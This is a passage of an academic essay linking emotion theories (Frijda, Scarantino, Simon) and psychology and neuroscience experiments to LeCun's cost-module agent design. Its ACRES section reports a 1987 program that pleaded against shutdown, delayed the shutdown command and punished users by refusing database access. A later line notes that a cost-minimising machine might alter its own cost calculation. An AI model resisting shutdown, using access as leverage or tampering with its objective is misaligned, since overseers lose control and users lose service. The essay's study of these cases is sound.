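Even so, evaluation continues after the appraisal. Ridderinkhof proposes that once a motive exists, the brain compares the costs and benefits of possible actions, predicts their effects and adjusts the choice if the prediction falls short. This is close to what LeCun's world model and cost module do in Mode-2. A follower of Frijda could therefore accept much of LeCun's planning loop as a description of how a frightened person picks an escape route, though the theories would still differ on what makes escape the goal.

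### ACRES, an emotional database

Den Uyl and Frijda had already sketched how to program such a system. One side of each rule describes a state the agent prefers, and the other raises or lowers the agent's tendencies to act on particular objects when an event fits or violates that preference.

Den Uyl and Frijda compared their model with one by Gordon Bower and Paul Cohen, in which each emotion has a level of activation. Suppose Sam, a big boy, hits little Johnny while both mothers watch. Johnny's mother is angry with Sam and sympathises with her son. Sam's mother might feel the same amounts of anger and sympathy, but both towards Sam. In Bower and Cohen's model the two women would be in the same state, because a level of activation doesn't record what produced it. In den Uyl and Frijda's model, Johnny's mother has two tendencies that fit together, and Sam's mother is torn between scolding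 her son and supporting him. LeCun's total cost has the same limitation as the activation levels, although his separate sub-costs keep some of the missing information.

Frijda and Swagerman presented ACRES, a working program that gave people access to a database, in *Can computers feel?* (1987). Its highest-ranked concern was staying in operation, followed by receiving fast, accurate and varied typing from the user. Answering queries ranked lower, and switching the display of its internal workings on and off ranked last.

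Moffat, Frijda and Phaf, in *Analysis of a model of emotions*, describe a session with the program ACRES in which the user kept entering the same command and pausing in between. ACRES printed complaints about the delays and the lack of variety. Asked to name its latest emotion, it reported self-hatred at 89%, anger at 88% and disgust at 79%. When the user typed the shutdown command, ACRES printed a plea for its life, and the command took effect only after the user entered it again. ACRES could also punish a user who ignored its complaints, first by refusing changes to the database and then by refusing all access.

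The program met many of the requirements that Moffat and colleagues set for a model of emotion. It had several concerns, did a real job and could influence its surroundings. It also showed some control precedence, because an ordinary command didn't displace the plea for its life. Users found its responses fairly plausible and felt some pressure to type faster.

ACRES's failures are more informative. It couldn't treat some situations as more urgent than others, and its emotions didn't vary properly in intensity, even though it printed percentages for them. Because it had almost no memory, it could be angry one minute and happy the next. It could also praise a user for typing quickly while scolding him for being boring. It didn't check whether its complaints had worked, so nothing prompted it to try anything else. An agent like this can prioritize a concern briefly but can't sustain that priority.

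Its planner was also closed to the rest of the program. After one concern sent it a goal, no other concern could evaluate the plan until it was complete. Moffat and colleagues wanted to let every concern evaluate a plan while it was being built, so that an angry employee, for example, would anticipate losing his job before he insulted his boss. LeCun's design is better in this respect, because his cost module rates every predicted state by all the drives that have any weight.

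ACRES also had no principled boundary between emotion and ordinary motivation. Its programmer set a level of importance, and every concern above that level counted as emotional. Moffat and colleagues suggested a better boundary. A hungry animal that finds food in the usual way is only motivated. If the usual way fails, or the animal expects it to fail, the problem starts to require the resources of the whole system, and emotion begins. This resembles Simon's point that practice makes people less emotional, since someone with a reliable routine seldom needs more than the routine.

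### Two men and a tiger

Scarantino turned Frijda's psychology into a philosophical theory. In *Explicating Emotions* (2005), he argued that an emotion is a system for managing urgency, which coordinates thought, perception and movement around a pressing tendency to act. His later *The Motivational Theory of Emotions* describes emotions as systems for controlling action whose function is to prioritise some goals over others. He divides control precedence into two parts. *Precedence* is the tendency's hold over attention and other activities, and *preparation* is the body getting ready to act.

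He defends the theory with a thought experiment. A tiger has escaped at a circus, and two men, both called Matt, see it. Both believe it is dangerous, want to avoid danger and believe they can escape by running. One is a soldier trained not to become afraid. He remembers where the exit is, picks up a child on the way and, when he finds the door locked, stands still because he has heard that this works best with tigers. The other works in a bank. He forgets the exit he has just come through, mistakes a shadow for a second tiger and tramples a child. He has heard the same advice, but can't make himself follow it.

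Scarantino concludes that the two men differ because only the bank employee has a tendency to flee that has taken control of what he notices, remembers and can bring himself to do. Beliefs and desires can't explain the difference, since both men have the same ones and the soldier wants to escape just as much.

The soldier and the bank employee may agree that the tiger is dangerous but disagree about whether they can cope with it. Frijda counts that judgment as part of appraisal, so a defender of evaluative theories could argue that the soldier's training changed his evaluation, and that the example therefore doesn't hold evaluation constant. This would identify a possible cause of the difference between the two men, but a theory of emotion also has to explain how the bank employee's belief that he can't cope affects his memory and his legs.

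Scarantino also criticises the philosopher Jesse Prinz's view that fear includes a signal meaning "less of this", where "this" is the fear itself. On that view, anything that ended the fear would do, including a pill, but people frightened by a tiger try to get away from the tiger. A machine that minimises a cost could similarly lower it by changing how the cost is calculated, which is why LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable.

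On Scarantino's account, most emotional action, unlike a reflex, goes through a second level of control. A man whose boss insults him has a tendency to attack, but he can check whether attacking fits his other goals and choose how to do it. He may give up the idea, or write a letter of complaint the next day. The letter counts as an emotional action if he formed the intention while angry and some of the anger's control precedence remains when he writes it.

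Scarantino counts more reflexes as emotional than Frijda does. He includes the automatic recoil from a suddenly looming car, because it has the same aim as fear and takes priority over everything else. He excludes the knee jerk because no emotion shares its aim.

Joy and sadness are harder for the theory to explain. Fear has a specific aim, but joy makes people ready for almost anything, and sadness makes them disengage from almost everything. Scarantino replies that the aim of joy is to engage with the world in general, and the aim of sadness is not to engage with it. This keeps both emotions within the theory, but an aim that broad explains little about what a joyful person will do next.

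### Do simple learners have emotions?

Hyvärinen (2022) argues in *Painful intelligence* that if emotion were only action readiness, it would be hard to see what was special about it. Even a very simple neural network can trigger action readiness when it is trained by *reinforcement learning*, which teaches a system to choose actions that bring reward.

Suppose such a network controls the robot with the soup and scores each possible action. Stepping forward scores 6 and reaching for the pan lid scores 4. Reaching for the lid is partly prepared, in the sense that a small change in what the camera sees could give it the highest score. This is at least similar to a readiness too weak to produce movement.

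The objection succeeds against a definition of emotion as readiness alone, but Frijda did not hold that view. In a paper published after his death, he calls action readiness the basis of emotions and says its importance goes far beyond them. *Basic Emotions or Ur-Emotions? (2011)* describes the underlying states of readiness as "not emotions at all". In the interview, Frijda counted readiness as one major component of emotion among several.

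His followers can also reply that the simple network lacks control precedence. When the pan catches fire, the score for reaching for the lid might rise to 9. The robot would then immediately stop what it was doing, which looks like an interruption. But if steam hid the flames for a second, the score would fall back to 4 and the robot would return to the soup, because nothing makes the new priority last. The network also processes each new image the same way as the last one, so the fire doesn't make it examine the stove more closely or search its memory for the lid.

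The reply therefore works against simple learners. Hyvärinen has some reason to accept it, since he distinguishes habits from emotions on similar grounds in *Emotions and desires as interrupts*. But the reply doesn't work against reinforcement learning in general. A larger learner with a memory and control over its own attention could learn to keep dealing with the fire until it was out. The learner would then have control precedence, no matter how it had acquired it.

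The reply also leaves Frijda's theory closer to Simon's than it first appears, because the power to interrupt is now part of what distinguishes emotion. Frijda adds persistence and a direction, such as away from a danger or against an opponent. Even with these additions, the theory includes too much. Ridderinkhof opens his account of emotional action with an irresistible urge to scratch an itch. The urge has a direction, takes over attention and comes back after interruptions, yet few people would call an itch an emotion.

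### Five roles

Between them, these theories and those of Simon and Sloman give emotion five roles in the control of an agent. The kitchen fire involves all of them:

| Role | In the kitchen | Who treats it as essential |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing what lies outside the current task | The man sees the flames while watching the soup | Simon, Sloman, Cosmides and Tooby |
| Interrupting the task | He stops walking | Simon |
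| Changing priorities | The fire comes before the soup | Simon, Oatley and Johnson-Laird, Frijda and colleagues, Scarantino |
| Redirecting attention and other processes | The lid stands out, and his hand gets ready | Oatley and Johnson-Laird, Cosmides and Tooby, Frijda and colleagues, Scarantino |
| Holding the new priority | He ignores the telephone until the fire is out | Oatley and Johnson-Laird, Frijda and colleagues, Scarantino |

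All of these theories require a mechanism that detects significant events, but they differ on what it must monitor. Simon's noticing process and Sloman's detector of abnormal states both monitor events outside the current task. Cosmides and Tooby's detectors respond to signs of danger whatever the person is doing. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, the event can also arise within the task, as when a jammed door makes someone angry. Frijda's appraisal likewise covers anything that matters to the person, including the task.

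Of these theorists, only Simon requires an actual interruption. Frijda and Scarantino require a *tendency* to interrupt, which the person may resist. Under Sloman's definition, any kind of disturbance is enough, or even a disposition to cause one. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's table, happiness keeps the current plan going. For Cosmides and Tooby, emotion programs shut down whatever would interfere, which may or may not include the current task.

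Simon's agent has to put the urgent need first, but Simon doesn't add a separate mechanism to keep it there. For Sloman, keeping a priority in place matters mainly in perturbance. Cosmides and Tooby list changed priorities as only one of the many processes that an emotion has to coordinate.

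## Do emotions in people and animals interrupt and reorganise?

The theorists who gave emotion these five roles argued mostly from design and everyday examples. Experimenters have since tested several of the roles, usually one at a time and with events much milder than a kitchen fire. They show people unpleasant pictures, play them unexpected sounds or put them under stress, and measure the effects on their attention, movements or brain activity.

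### Emotion-induced blindness

Suppose a woman watches a series of photographs of landscapes and streets, shown at ten a second. One is turned on its side, and her only task is to report whether it is turned to the left or the right. She is more likely to answer wrongly if an irrelevant violent picture appears a fifth of a second before the sideways one.

The psychologist Steven Most and his colleagues published this experiment in 2005 and named the effect *emotion-induced blindness*. Each series contained 17 pictures, and the turned picture came either two or eight places after the distracting one. When it came two places after, people were less accurate if the distracting picture was violent than if it was neutral. When it came eight places after, or 0.8 seconds later, the difference had gone. Scrambled versions of the violent pictures, which kept the colours but showed nothing recognisable,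 did not reduce accuracy in this way. Goodhew and Edwards (2022) review the experiment and later work in *Don’t look now! Emotion-induced blindness*.

Other researchers have replicated the result many times, and erotic pictures cause the blindness too. Offering men money for correct answers didn't protect them from the effect of erotic pictures. Warning people that a gruesome picture was coming reduced the effect a little but never removed it. The blindness is hard to prevent, which fits Hyvärinen's argument that an alarm would be useless if people could switch it off at will.

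Kennedy and Mather (2026), in *About time?*, found the effect again in experiments with 236 and 431 students. The type of distracting picture had a partial eta squared of .40 in the first and .42 in the second. This statistic is the share of the variation in accuracy that a factor accounts for, leaving aside what the other factors explain, and .14 is conventionally considered large. The .40 and .42 figures include trials with no distracting picture, so they don't measure the effect of emotion alone. A third experiment, with 259 students, gave .52 but used no neutral pictures. Even a neutral picture can lower accuracy slightly if it looks different from the landscapes around it, so this experiment can't separate the effect of emotion from the effect of looking different.

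These experiments show that emotional pictures redirect attention, but it is less clear that they interrupt anything. According to one leading explanation, the brain first registers each picture in a fragile form. A slower stage, which can handle only a few pictures at a time, then makes some of them stable enough to report. The violent picture occupies this stage, and later pictures overwrite the target before this stage can process it. The woman may therefore miss the target without ever stopping her search. She may not be frightened either, since a picture can affect attention much faster than it changes how someone feels.

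People detect a target more easily when it is emotional, according to *Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition*, so emotional pictures don't only disrupt perception. Emotional material seems to get priority, and perception of other pictures seems to get worse only when it needs the same resources.

### Measuring attention to threat

Researchers often measure attention to threat with the *dot-probe task*. Two pictures appear together, such as a frightened face above a calm one. After about half a second both vanish, and a dot replaces one of them. If people respond faster when the dot replaces the frightened face, researchers infer that people were already attending to that spot.

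An influential meta-analysis from 2007 found this bias towards threat only in anxious people, and later analyses make even that doubtful. Kruijt, Parsons and Fox (2019) combined patients' pre-treatment scores in *A Meta-Analysis of Bias at Baseline in RCTs of Attention Bias Modification* and found no evidence of the bias in clinical anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. For paranoia, *Attentional bias in paranoia* gives an average effect size of 0.19 on tasks of this kind. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.46, so the true effect could be zero.

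Anxious people might instead be slower to look *away* from threats. Watson, Pearson and Le Pelley (2025), in *Isolating delayed attentional disengagement from biased orienting to signals of threat*, examined 58 data sets and concluded that most of the experiments couldn't test this. In the usable ones, with 759 participants, there was some evidence that very anxious people took longer to shift their attention from a threatening picture. But someone who freezes at the sight of a spider will press a key late even if their attention has already moved on, and the evidence disappeared when Watson and colleagues kept only the tasks that could rule out freezing. A control theorist would still count freezing as an interruption.

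The dot-probe task also has very poor *reliability*, which here means how well a person's score on some trials predicts their score on the rest. *No Evidence of Reliability Across 36 Variations of the Emotional Dot-Probe Task* reports tests of 36 versions on 9,600 people. None had a reliability above zero, and reliability was similarly poor for anxious participants.

Researchers can't use scores like these to distinguish people with a strong bias from people with a weak one, or to establish whether anxious people are more biased. Failing to find a link with anxiety is therefore weak evidence that none exists. In *Dynamics of Attentional Bias to Threat in Anxious Adults*, Zvielli, Bernstein and Koster (2014) sorted 106 anxious people by their scores: 34% had a bias towards threats, 21% had one away from them, and another 34% had a bias towards some kinds of threat and away from others. Given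 the task's reliability, many of these people might be put in a different group if they took the test again.

A group average can still be informative. Suppose everyone responds 20 milliseconds faster to a dot that replaces a threat, and all other variation in their scores is random. The reliability would be zero because everyone has the same underlying bias, but the average over many people would be close to 20 milliseconds.

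Brain recordings suggest that threats do draw attention, at least briefly. Researchers use an electrical signal called the N2pc to track shifts of attention. By this measure, which is moderately reliable, people's attention clearly moves towards threatening pictures (Kappenman, Farrens and colleagues, 2014, *Behavioral and ERP measures of attentional bias to threat*). Attention may jump to the threat and leave again before the dot appears.

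### Threats against goals

Vogt, Houwer and colleagues (2013), in *Competing for attentional priority*, gave people a temporary goal by adding a second task to the dot-probe task. In three experiments, pictures relevant to this goal drew attention even when a threat appeared at the same time. The same was true of very anxious people, and of people who saw a coloured patch warning of a real, unpleasant noise.

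In *Attentional Priority for Temporary Goals*, Wentura and Wirth replicated the first experiment with 35 students. Between dot-probe trials, the students pressed a key whenever a particular picture, such as a mug, appeared in the centre of the screen. In the dot-probe trials, they reported whether a black square was at the top or the bottom. Another 30 students instead reported whether the target was a *p* or a *q*. This tests attention more strictly, because a picture at the top of the screen might prompt the answer "top" without attracting attention, but it can't prompt the answer "p".

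The table gives the number of milliseconds by which people responded faster when the target replaced the first picture in each pair:

| Pair of pictures | Top or bottom? | *p* or *q*? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and neutral | 39 | 20 |
| Goal and threat | 48 | 26 |
| Threat and neutral | 1 | −10 |

Across both kinds of goal trial, the average advantage was 1.82 standard deviations of people's scores in the first group and 0.67 in the second. The threatening pictures drew no attention in the first group and seem to have repelled it slightly in the second. Schmidt and Wentura, in *Do Goal Related Attention Effects Hold Under Appropriate Timing Conditions?*, found the same priority for goals when the target appeared only 100 milliseconds after the pictures, which leaves little time to shift attention deliberately.

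Wentura and Wirth's experiments don't show that a goal removed a bias towards threat, because every student had the goal and there may have been no bias to remove. *Now you see it, now you don't* is more useful because it compares people with different background goals. A neutral goal weakened socially anxious people's bias towards angry faces, and a goal that concerned threat strengthened it. Schrooten, Van Damme and colleagues (2012), in *Nonpain goal pursuit inhibits attentional bias to pain*, found that pursuing a goal unrelated to pain similarly weakened the bias towards pain. However, Liu, Wang and Wang (2020), in *The priority of goal-relevant information and evolutionarily threatening information*, note that some studies have found that threats take priority over goals.

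Goals may guide attention better here than in the blindness experiments because people in the dot-probe task can attend to the other picture, whereas the violent picture in a rapid series appears exactly where they have to look. Familiarity may also have helped, since each student in Wentura and Wirth's experiments saw the same two threatening pictures, each more than a hundred times.

A control theorist can accept these results. Simon expected a hungrier rat to be harder to interrupt, and the threshold of Sloman's attention filter rises when a person is doing something important. But both theories could also have explained the results if the threat had prevailed over the goal, so these results support them only modestly.

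### Surprise, noradrenaline and stopping

The *locus coeruleus* is a tiny cluster of neurons in the brainstem that supplies most of the brain with *noradrenaline*, a chemical that changes how readily other neurons respond. Its cells fire in short bursts when something important or very unexpected happens. According to two proposals, these bursts are control signals.

Sebastien Bouret and Susan Sara suggested in 2005 that a burst resets the brain's networks, interrupting their current activity so that they can reorganise for a new behaviour. *Could LC-NE-Dependent Adjustment of Neural Gain Drive Functional Brain Network Reorganization?* explains that they built on studies showing that chemicals of this kind can reconfigure simple circuits in crustaceans. It also gives the example of rats learning to tell odours apart. Whenever a flashing light signalled a new trial, the cells fired and the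 rat turned towards the port that delivered the odour.

Peter Dayan and Angela Yu proposed in 2006 that the burst is an interrupt in much the same sense as in computing, triggered by an event the animal didn't expect in its current task. Their proposal focuses on what triggers the signal, and Bouret and Sara's on what the signal does next, so both could be right. *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* reports results that largely support a theory combining Bouret and Sara's reset with an earlier version of Dayan and Yu's idea. In the combined theory, a surprising event resets the networks that represent what situation the animal is in.

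In people, researchers usually measure the pupil, which tends to widen when the locus coeruleus fires. In *Pupil-linked phasic arousal evoked by violation but not emergence of regularity*, listeners heard rapid sequences of sounds they had no reason to follow. Their pupils widened when a regular pattern broke down, but not when one emerged. This supports the interrupt proposal, because a broken pattern means the listener's predictions have failed. The evidence is indirect, though, and a broken pattern of tones presumably causes little emotion.

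An interrupt also has to stop what the animal is doing. This seems to depend partly on the *subthalamic nucleus*, a small structure deep in the brain. Fife, Gutierrez-Reed and colleagues found that briefly activating this nucleus with light was enough to interrupt a bout of licking in mice (*Causal role for the subthalamic nucleus in interrupting behavior*, 2017). Wessel, Jenkinson and colleagues recorded brain activity from the scalps of healthy people and from the subthalamic nuclei of patients with Parkinson's disease. They concluded that the mechanism by which surprise suppresses movement also disrupts verbal memory (*Surprise disrupts cognition via a fronto-basal ganglia suppressive mechanism*, 2016).

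In *Activation of Subthalamic Nucleus Stop Circuit Disrupts Cognitive Performance*, Heston, Friedman and colleagues (2020) gave mice a task that required them to remember a location briefly. A surprising event made the mice respond more slowly and make more errors, and so did activating the subthalamic nucleus. Inhibiting the nucleus during the surprise eliminated the slowing but not the extra errors. Surprise therefore seems to affect the mice through at least two processes, only one of which depends on this nucleus.

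The mouse experiments are the strongest evidence of interruption here, because the researchers caused it directly, but they have the least to do with emotion. A light can stop a mouse from licking without frightening it. Surprise in people doesn't have to be emotional either. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* uses the example of a familiar shirt in the fridge, which is surprising but not new. A person might well stop and stare at the shirt, but few would call the pause an emotion.

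### The brain under stress

In *Stress-related noradrenergic activity prompts large-scale neural network reconfiguration*, Hermans, Van Marle and colleagues (2011) studied people's brains during a frightening experience. A network that includes the amygdala, the hypothalamus and several areas of the cortex became more responsive, and its parts became more closely connected. These changes were larger in people with a stronger stress response. A drug that blocks some noradrenaline receptors reduced the changes, but a drug that blocks production of the stress hormone cortisol did not.

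This resembles the global signal that Oatley and Johnson-Laird compared to a hormone. The network is involved in both bodily arousal and the redirection of attention, so its reorganisation could explain why the two change together. However, Hermans and colleagues measured activity and connections, which don't show whether a person's goals or memories also changed.

In later tests, drugs that raise noradrenaline didn't reproduce the reorganisation, which suggests that noradrenaline alone doesn't cause it. In *No changes in triple network engagement following (combined) noradrenergic and glucocorticoid stimulation*, raising noradrenaline, with or without a drug that acts like cortisol, didn't change how healthy men engaged three large brain networks. In *Effects of stress-related neuromodulators on amygdala and hippocampus resting state functional connectivity*, the drug yohimbine raised a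 marker of noradrenaline in people's saliva, but their amygdala and hippocampus had the same connections as in people who took a placebo.

Noradrenaline may therefore contribute to the change but be unable to produce it alone. The change could also require a threat, since the people who took yohimbine were resting in the scanner and had nothing to fear. A stronger signal also isn't always more effective. *Dynamic Shifts in Large-Scale Brain Network Balance As a Function of Arousal* reports that a network that tracks arousal had its strongest links with the executive control network at moderate arousal. Very high arousal might therefore make it harder for a frightened person to organise a response.

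### Why the parts of an emotion don't always match

If a single program or signal produces all the changes in fear, we might expect feelings, heart rate and behaviour to change together. Psychologists call this *coherence*, and they generally find less of it than such theories suggest. *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* explains that how much they find depends on which parts of an emotion they compare. According to research cited in *Interoception and sexual response in women with low sexual desire*, the bodily responses, feelings and behaviour in fear and anxiety often occur at different times and are at least partly independent.

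*Culture Moderates the Relationship Between Emotional Fit and Collective Aspects of Well-Being* describes one attempt to explain this, which divides emotion between a fast, automatic system that includes bodily responses and a slower, reflective one that includes feelings. Measures within each system correlate with one another, but measures from different systems correlate weakly or not at all.

These findings are a problem for any theory in which one signal changes all responses together, but less of a problem for Cosmides and Tooby, whose fear program can speed up the heart or slow it down. Suppose fear makes two people run and two freeze, and the runners' hearts speed up by 10 beats a minute while the others' slow down by 10. The average change is zero, even though fear changed everyone's heart rate. *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* cites research on animals and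 people in which defensive behaviour was flexible rather than stereotyped. This also fits Frijda's idea that readiness has an aim but no fixed action.

This defence allows fear to raise the heart rate, lower it or leave it unchanged, so a change in heart rate is evidence of a coordinated program only if the theory predicted that change in advance.

### How well the evidence supports the five roles

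There is good evidence that people notice events unrelated to what they are doing. They respond to violent pictures that are irrelevant to their task and to changes in sounds that they have no reason to follow. There is also good evidence that emotion redirects attention, at least for a fraction of a second. The evidence that it redirects other processes is thinner and comes mainly from studies of brain networks under stress.

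There is good evidence that surprise causes interruption, but the experiments that show this most directly don't involve any evident emotion. It is plausible that fear uses the same stopping mechanism, since an attacking dog, for example, is usually a surprise as well as a threat.

The evidence for changed priorities is weaker. In most of these experiments, the researchers set the goal and people keep pursuing it. A violent picture may draw a person's attention without changing what they are trying to do.

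The evidence is weakest for the claim that emotion *holds* a new priority. Emotion-induced blindness is over within a second, although Goodhew and Edwards cite a finding that it lasts longer when people are expecting a shock. They also describe a study in which people with stronger blindness had more trouble ending their worries but were not more likely to start new ones. Control precedence might look like this, but links between the blindness and personal traits have often failed to replicate. *How the Acute Psychosocial Stress Response Ends* describes network changes that continue after stress and are partly reversible, and calls the evidence on recovery preliminary. Part of the difficulty is that few experiments last long enough, or frighten people enough, to test whether a priority persists.

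### Separating the rating from its effects

Learned value can make a harmless picture capture attention. In one experiment that Goodhew and Edwards describe, researchers paired a blast of white noise with pictures of birds for some people and pictures of cars for others. Those pictures then caused emotion-induced blindness. Because the noise was paired with different pictures for different people, the pictures themselves can't explain the result. Pairing pictures with the sound of ocean waves did not have this effect, so the unpleasantness of the noise mattered.

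Value also affects the locus coeruleus, where a response that starts with novelty can come to depend on what the event is worth to the animal. *Behavioral correlates of activity of optogenetically identified locus coeruleus noradrenergic neurons* reports that these cells in rats fire at a new stimulus but soon stop unless it predicts a reward.

But how bad something is doesn't fully determine how much attention it captures. Goodhew and Edwards report that disgusting pictures caused more blindness than frightening ones, even when researchers controlled for how unpleasant and arousing the pictures were. In the dot-probe experiments, pictures of attacking animals and armed people drew no more attention than neutral ones. The students may have stopped finding these pictures threatening after seeing them so many times, so this is weaker evidence that people can rate something as bad without it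 capturing their attention.

Kennedy and Mather tried to change students' outlook before the task by asking some to imagine that they had six months to live and others that they would live to 120. In the first two experiments, the students who imagined an early death reported a worse change in mood than those who imagined a long life. Yet the exercise didn't significantly change how much positive or negative pictures distracted students in any of the three experiments. It seems hard to change how strongly a picture captures people's attention by having them think about their lives for a few minutes.

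Interruption can also occur without any apparent rating of good or bad. A broken pattern of tones is unexpected but hardly bad, and a light that activates a mouse's subthalamic nucleus bypasses any rating the mouse might make. Evaluation and interruption are therefore partly separable, although closely connected in ordinary emotion. The birds and cars show that learned value can make an event capture attention, while the goal experiments suggest that what a person is already doing can limit this effect.

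## Can a number that rates plans change what an agent attends to?

Experiments on people can only partly separate a rating from its effects, but with a machine we can list exactly which numbers it computes and what it does with each. The strongest argument for LeCun's cost module is that a machine that keeps replanning needs no separate interrupt, because a change in its ratings is enough to change what it does.

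### The soup robot sees a fire

The robot near the stove preferred continuing to the table, at a total cost of 3, over turning back, at a total cost of 9. Suppose a pan catches fire and the robot sees it just before making its next plan. If the robot continues, the fire grows and adds intrinsic costs of 2, 4 and 8 over the next three steps. If it turns back and covers the pan, the fire adds only 2, 1 and 0.

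| Plan | Task costs | Fire costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on to the table | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 | 17 |
| Turn back to the stove | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 12 |

The robot turns back without any part of it sending an interrupt. It looked at the kitchen and compared its plans, as it does after every action, and this time the other plan rated better. Anyone watching would think it had abandoned the soup for something more urgent.

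The low battery in the earlier example had no such effect because it added 50 to both plans. Going on had been ahead by 6, but the fire adds 11 more to it than to turning back, so turning back is now ahead.

The result depends on how far ahead the robot plans. If it plans only one step ahead, going on has a cost of 4 and turning back has a cost of 5, so it would carry on with the soup. Over two steps, both plans have a total cost of 9. The fire makes going on clearly worse only at the third step. The critic could make up for a short horizon by predicting the costs beyond it, but only if it had learned in training what happens to burning pans.

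### A proof that interrupting pays

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved a general result about agents that change course in this way. Their agents choose between *options*, which are courses of action such as opening a door or travelling to a city. An option consists of the states in which the agent can start it, a policy that picks the actions, and a rule for when it ends. Normally the agent follows an option to its end before choosing another, like the robot that finished the washing-up before it moved the pan.

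Let Q(s, o) be the total reward that the agent can expect if it is in state s, follows option o to its end and then goes on choosing as usual. Let V(s) be the total that it can expect if it chooses afresh in s. The agent should drop the option when

Q(s, o) < V(s)

A cost is a negative reward, so continuing is worth −17 to the soup robot. If the robot always picks the best option available, choosing again is worth −12, so it should drop the soup.

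The theorem is that an agent that follows this rule never does worse on average than one that always finishes what it starts. If it has any chance of reaching a state where the rule makes it switch, it does strictly better. If the agent switches once and then goes back to always finishing what it starts, the definitions of Q and V imply that it can expect to do at least as well as if it had continued. The same argument applies to each later switch. The guarantee holds even if the agent doesn't take every opportunity to switch.

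Sutton and colleagues illustrated the gain with two simulations. In one, an agent crossed an open space using seven controllers, each of which steered it straight to a different landmark. The best route that finished every leg took 600 steps. When the agent could interrupt a leg, it cut the corners and took 474 steps, not far from the minimum of 425. In the other, an agent had to move a mass from position 0 to position 2, but one of its two controllers always brought the mass to a stop at 1. By switching controllers early, the agent avoided the stop and needed 121 steps instead of more than 200.

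These results concern rewards added up until a goal is reached, or rewards that count for less the later they come. LeCun instead describes the agent's overall aim as staying in states that minimise its *average* cost. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the interruption method to average rewards, so this difference is not a good objection to applying the idea to his design.

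The landmark simulation also shows that the same ratings can produce different behaviour. The agent that took 600 steps had the same values for Q and V as the one that took 474. At every corner, the slower agent could have worked out that finishing the leg was a waste of time, but it had no rule for ending the leg for that reason. The faster agent compares the two values at each step and stops the option when the comparison favours switching. The ratings can be used to identify when an interruption would help, but the agent needs both the comparison and the stopping rule to carry it out.

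The guarantee has other conditions that a robot in a kitchen may not meet. The values have to be right. The description of the state has to include everything that affects what happens next, including a burning pan. Because V depends on the options that the agent would choose, an agent with no option for dealing with fires gets no benefit from choosing afresh. The theorem also assumes that checking and switching take no time or computation. Sutton and colleagues argue that checking usually takes far less computation than working out the values. That is true of an agent that has stored them, but the soup robot has to work out its totals again each time by simulating the kitchen.

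### Ratings that direct attention and thought

So far the ratings have chosen between actions. The neuroscientists Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen (2013), in *The Expected Value of Control*, proposed that the brain also uses ratings to decide what to attend to and how hard. Their theory concerns *control signals*, such as an instruction to attend to the colour of a printed word and ignore what the word means. A signal has a target and an intensity, and an intense signal costs more effort. Its expected value is

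EVC(signal, state) = Σ P(outcome | signal, state) × value(outcome) − cost(signal)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and the brain chooses the signal with the highest result.

This can be applied to the soup. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pan is on fire behind the robot, and that it can find out only by looking. If it goes on without looking, its expected cost is

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 17 = 4.4

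If looking costs 0.2 and lets it choose the right plan, its expected cost is

0.2 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 = 4.1

So the agent should look. Looking saves 5 whenever there is a fire, so it is worth the 0.2 if the chance of fire is above 4%. Here a number that rates plans does change what an agent attends to, and for a good reason.

It isn't clear that LeCun's planner would get this right, because its actor searches for the best *sequence* of actions. "Look, then go on" has an expected cost of 4.6 and is always worse than going on without looking. The benefit of looking appears only if the planner can compare plans with branches, such as "look, then turn back if there is a fire". The robot would make a new plan after looking, but a planner that rates fixed sequences doesn't account for that in advance. LeCun also suggests a drive for curiosity, which would give new situations a low cost. That might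 make the robot look around, but it would attract the robot to a new tablecloth as readily as to smoke.

Shenhav and his co-authors don't think valuation is enough for control either. They divide control into monitoring the situation, specifying the best signal and regulating the processes that the signal is meant to change. They assign the first two to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, and the third to other regions, including the lateral prefrontal cortex. If the connection between these regions failed, a person could keep watching the soup even though their dorsal anterior cingulate cortex had calculated that they should look at the stove.

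Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also develops theories of the brain, gives a single rating even more power in his *Valence series* (2023). "Valence" is his term for a number that the brain assigns to whatever a person is thinking. If the number is positive, the brain keeps the thought and carries out any action that is part of it. If it is negative, the brain discards the thought and comes up with another. The thought "I'm taking the soup to the table" has positive valence until it includes the flames. Then its valence drops below zero, so the man stops thinking it and stops walking.

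That comes close to what control theorists want, and it uses just one number. But Byrnes defines valence partly by its effect on thoughts, and that effect depends on a mechanism that keeps some thoughts and discards others. A rating alone doesn't include this mechanism. A negative valence also doesn't determine what the man should think about instead.

Another difficulty is that the thought of a fire is itself unpleasant, so a brain that discarded every unpleasant thought would soon stop thinking about the fire. Byrnes accepts that something like this happens in wishful thinking. For the cases where it doesn't, he appeals to involuntary attention. An itch or an anxious feeling can keep forcing a subject back into a person's mind even though thinking about it is unpleasant. This is sensible, but it adds a mechanism beyond rating plans, and that mechanism looks a lot like an interrupt.

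### The cost module and the five roles

Of the functions on the control theorists' list, the cost module is best at changing priorities. When the fire is in view, the robot deals with the stove before the soup, and if the flames are small enough, it correctly deals with the soup first.

Noticing is harder, because the intrinsic cost gets its input from the perception module or the world model's predictions and can't rate what they leave out. LeCun wants perception to extract only what is relevant to the current task, since most of what the sensors pick up is irrelevant. If perception is set for carrying soup and omits the stove, the fire costs are zero under both plans. The totals are then 3 and 9 again, and the robot walks away from a burning pan. Making the drive to avoid fire a thousand times stronger wouldn't help, because it would only multiply a cost of zero.

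A defender of the cost module could reply that costs can also train perception. In LeCun's design, the machine can trace how each feature of the perceived state affects the cost and use this to make perception better, over time, at picking out things that matter to the agent's drives. This seems to be a real way for a cost to shape attention. But the training signal comes from costs that the module has registered. If perception leaves a fire out of the state, the fire produces no cost that could reveal the omission. The robot would have to incur some other cost that the module does register, such as damage to its arm, and learn to connect it with what its camera had shown earlier. Training is also too slow to help the robot notice a fire that is already burning.

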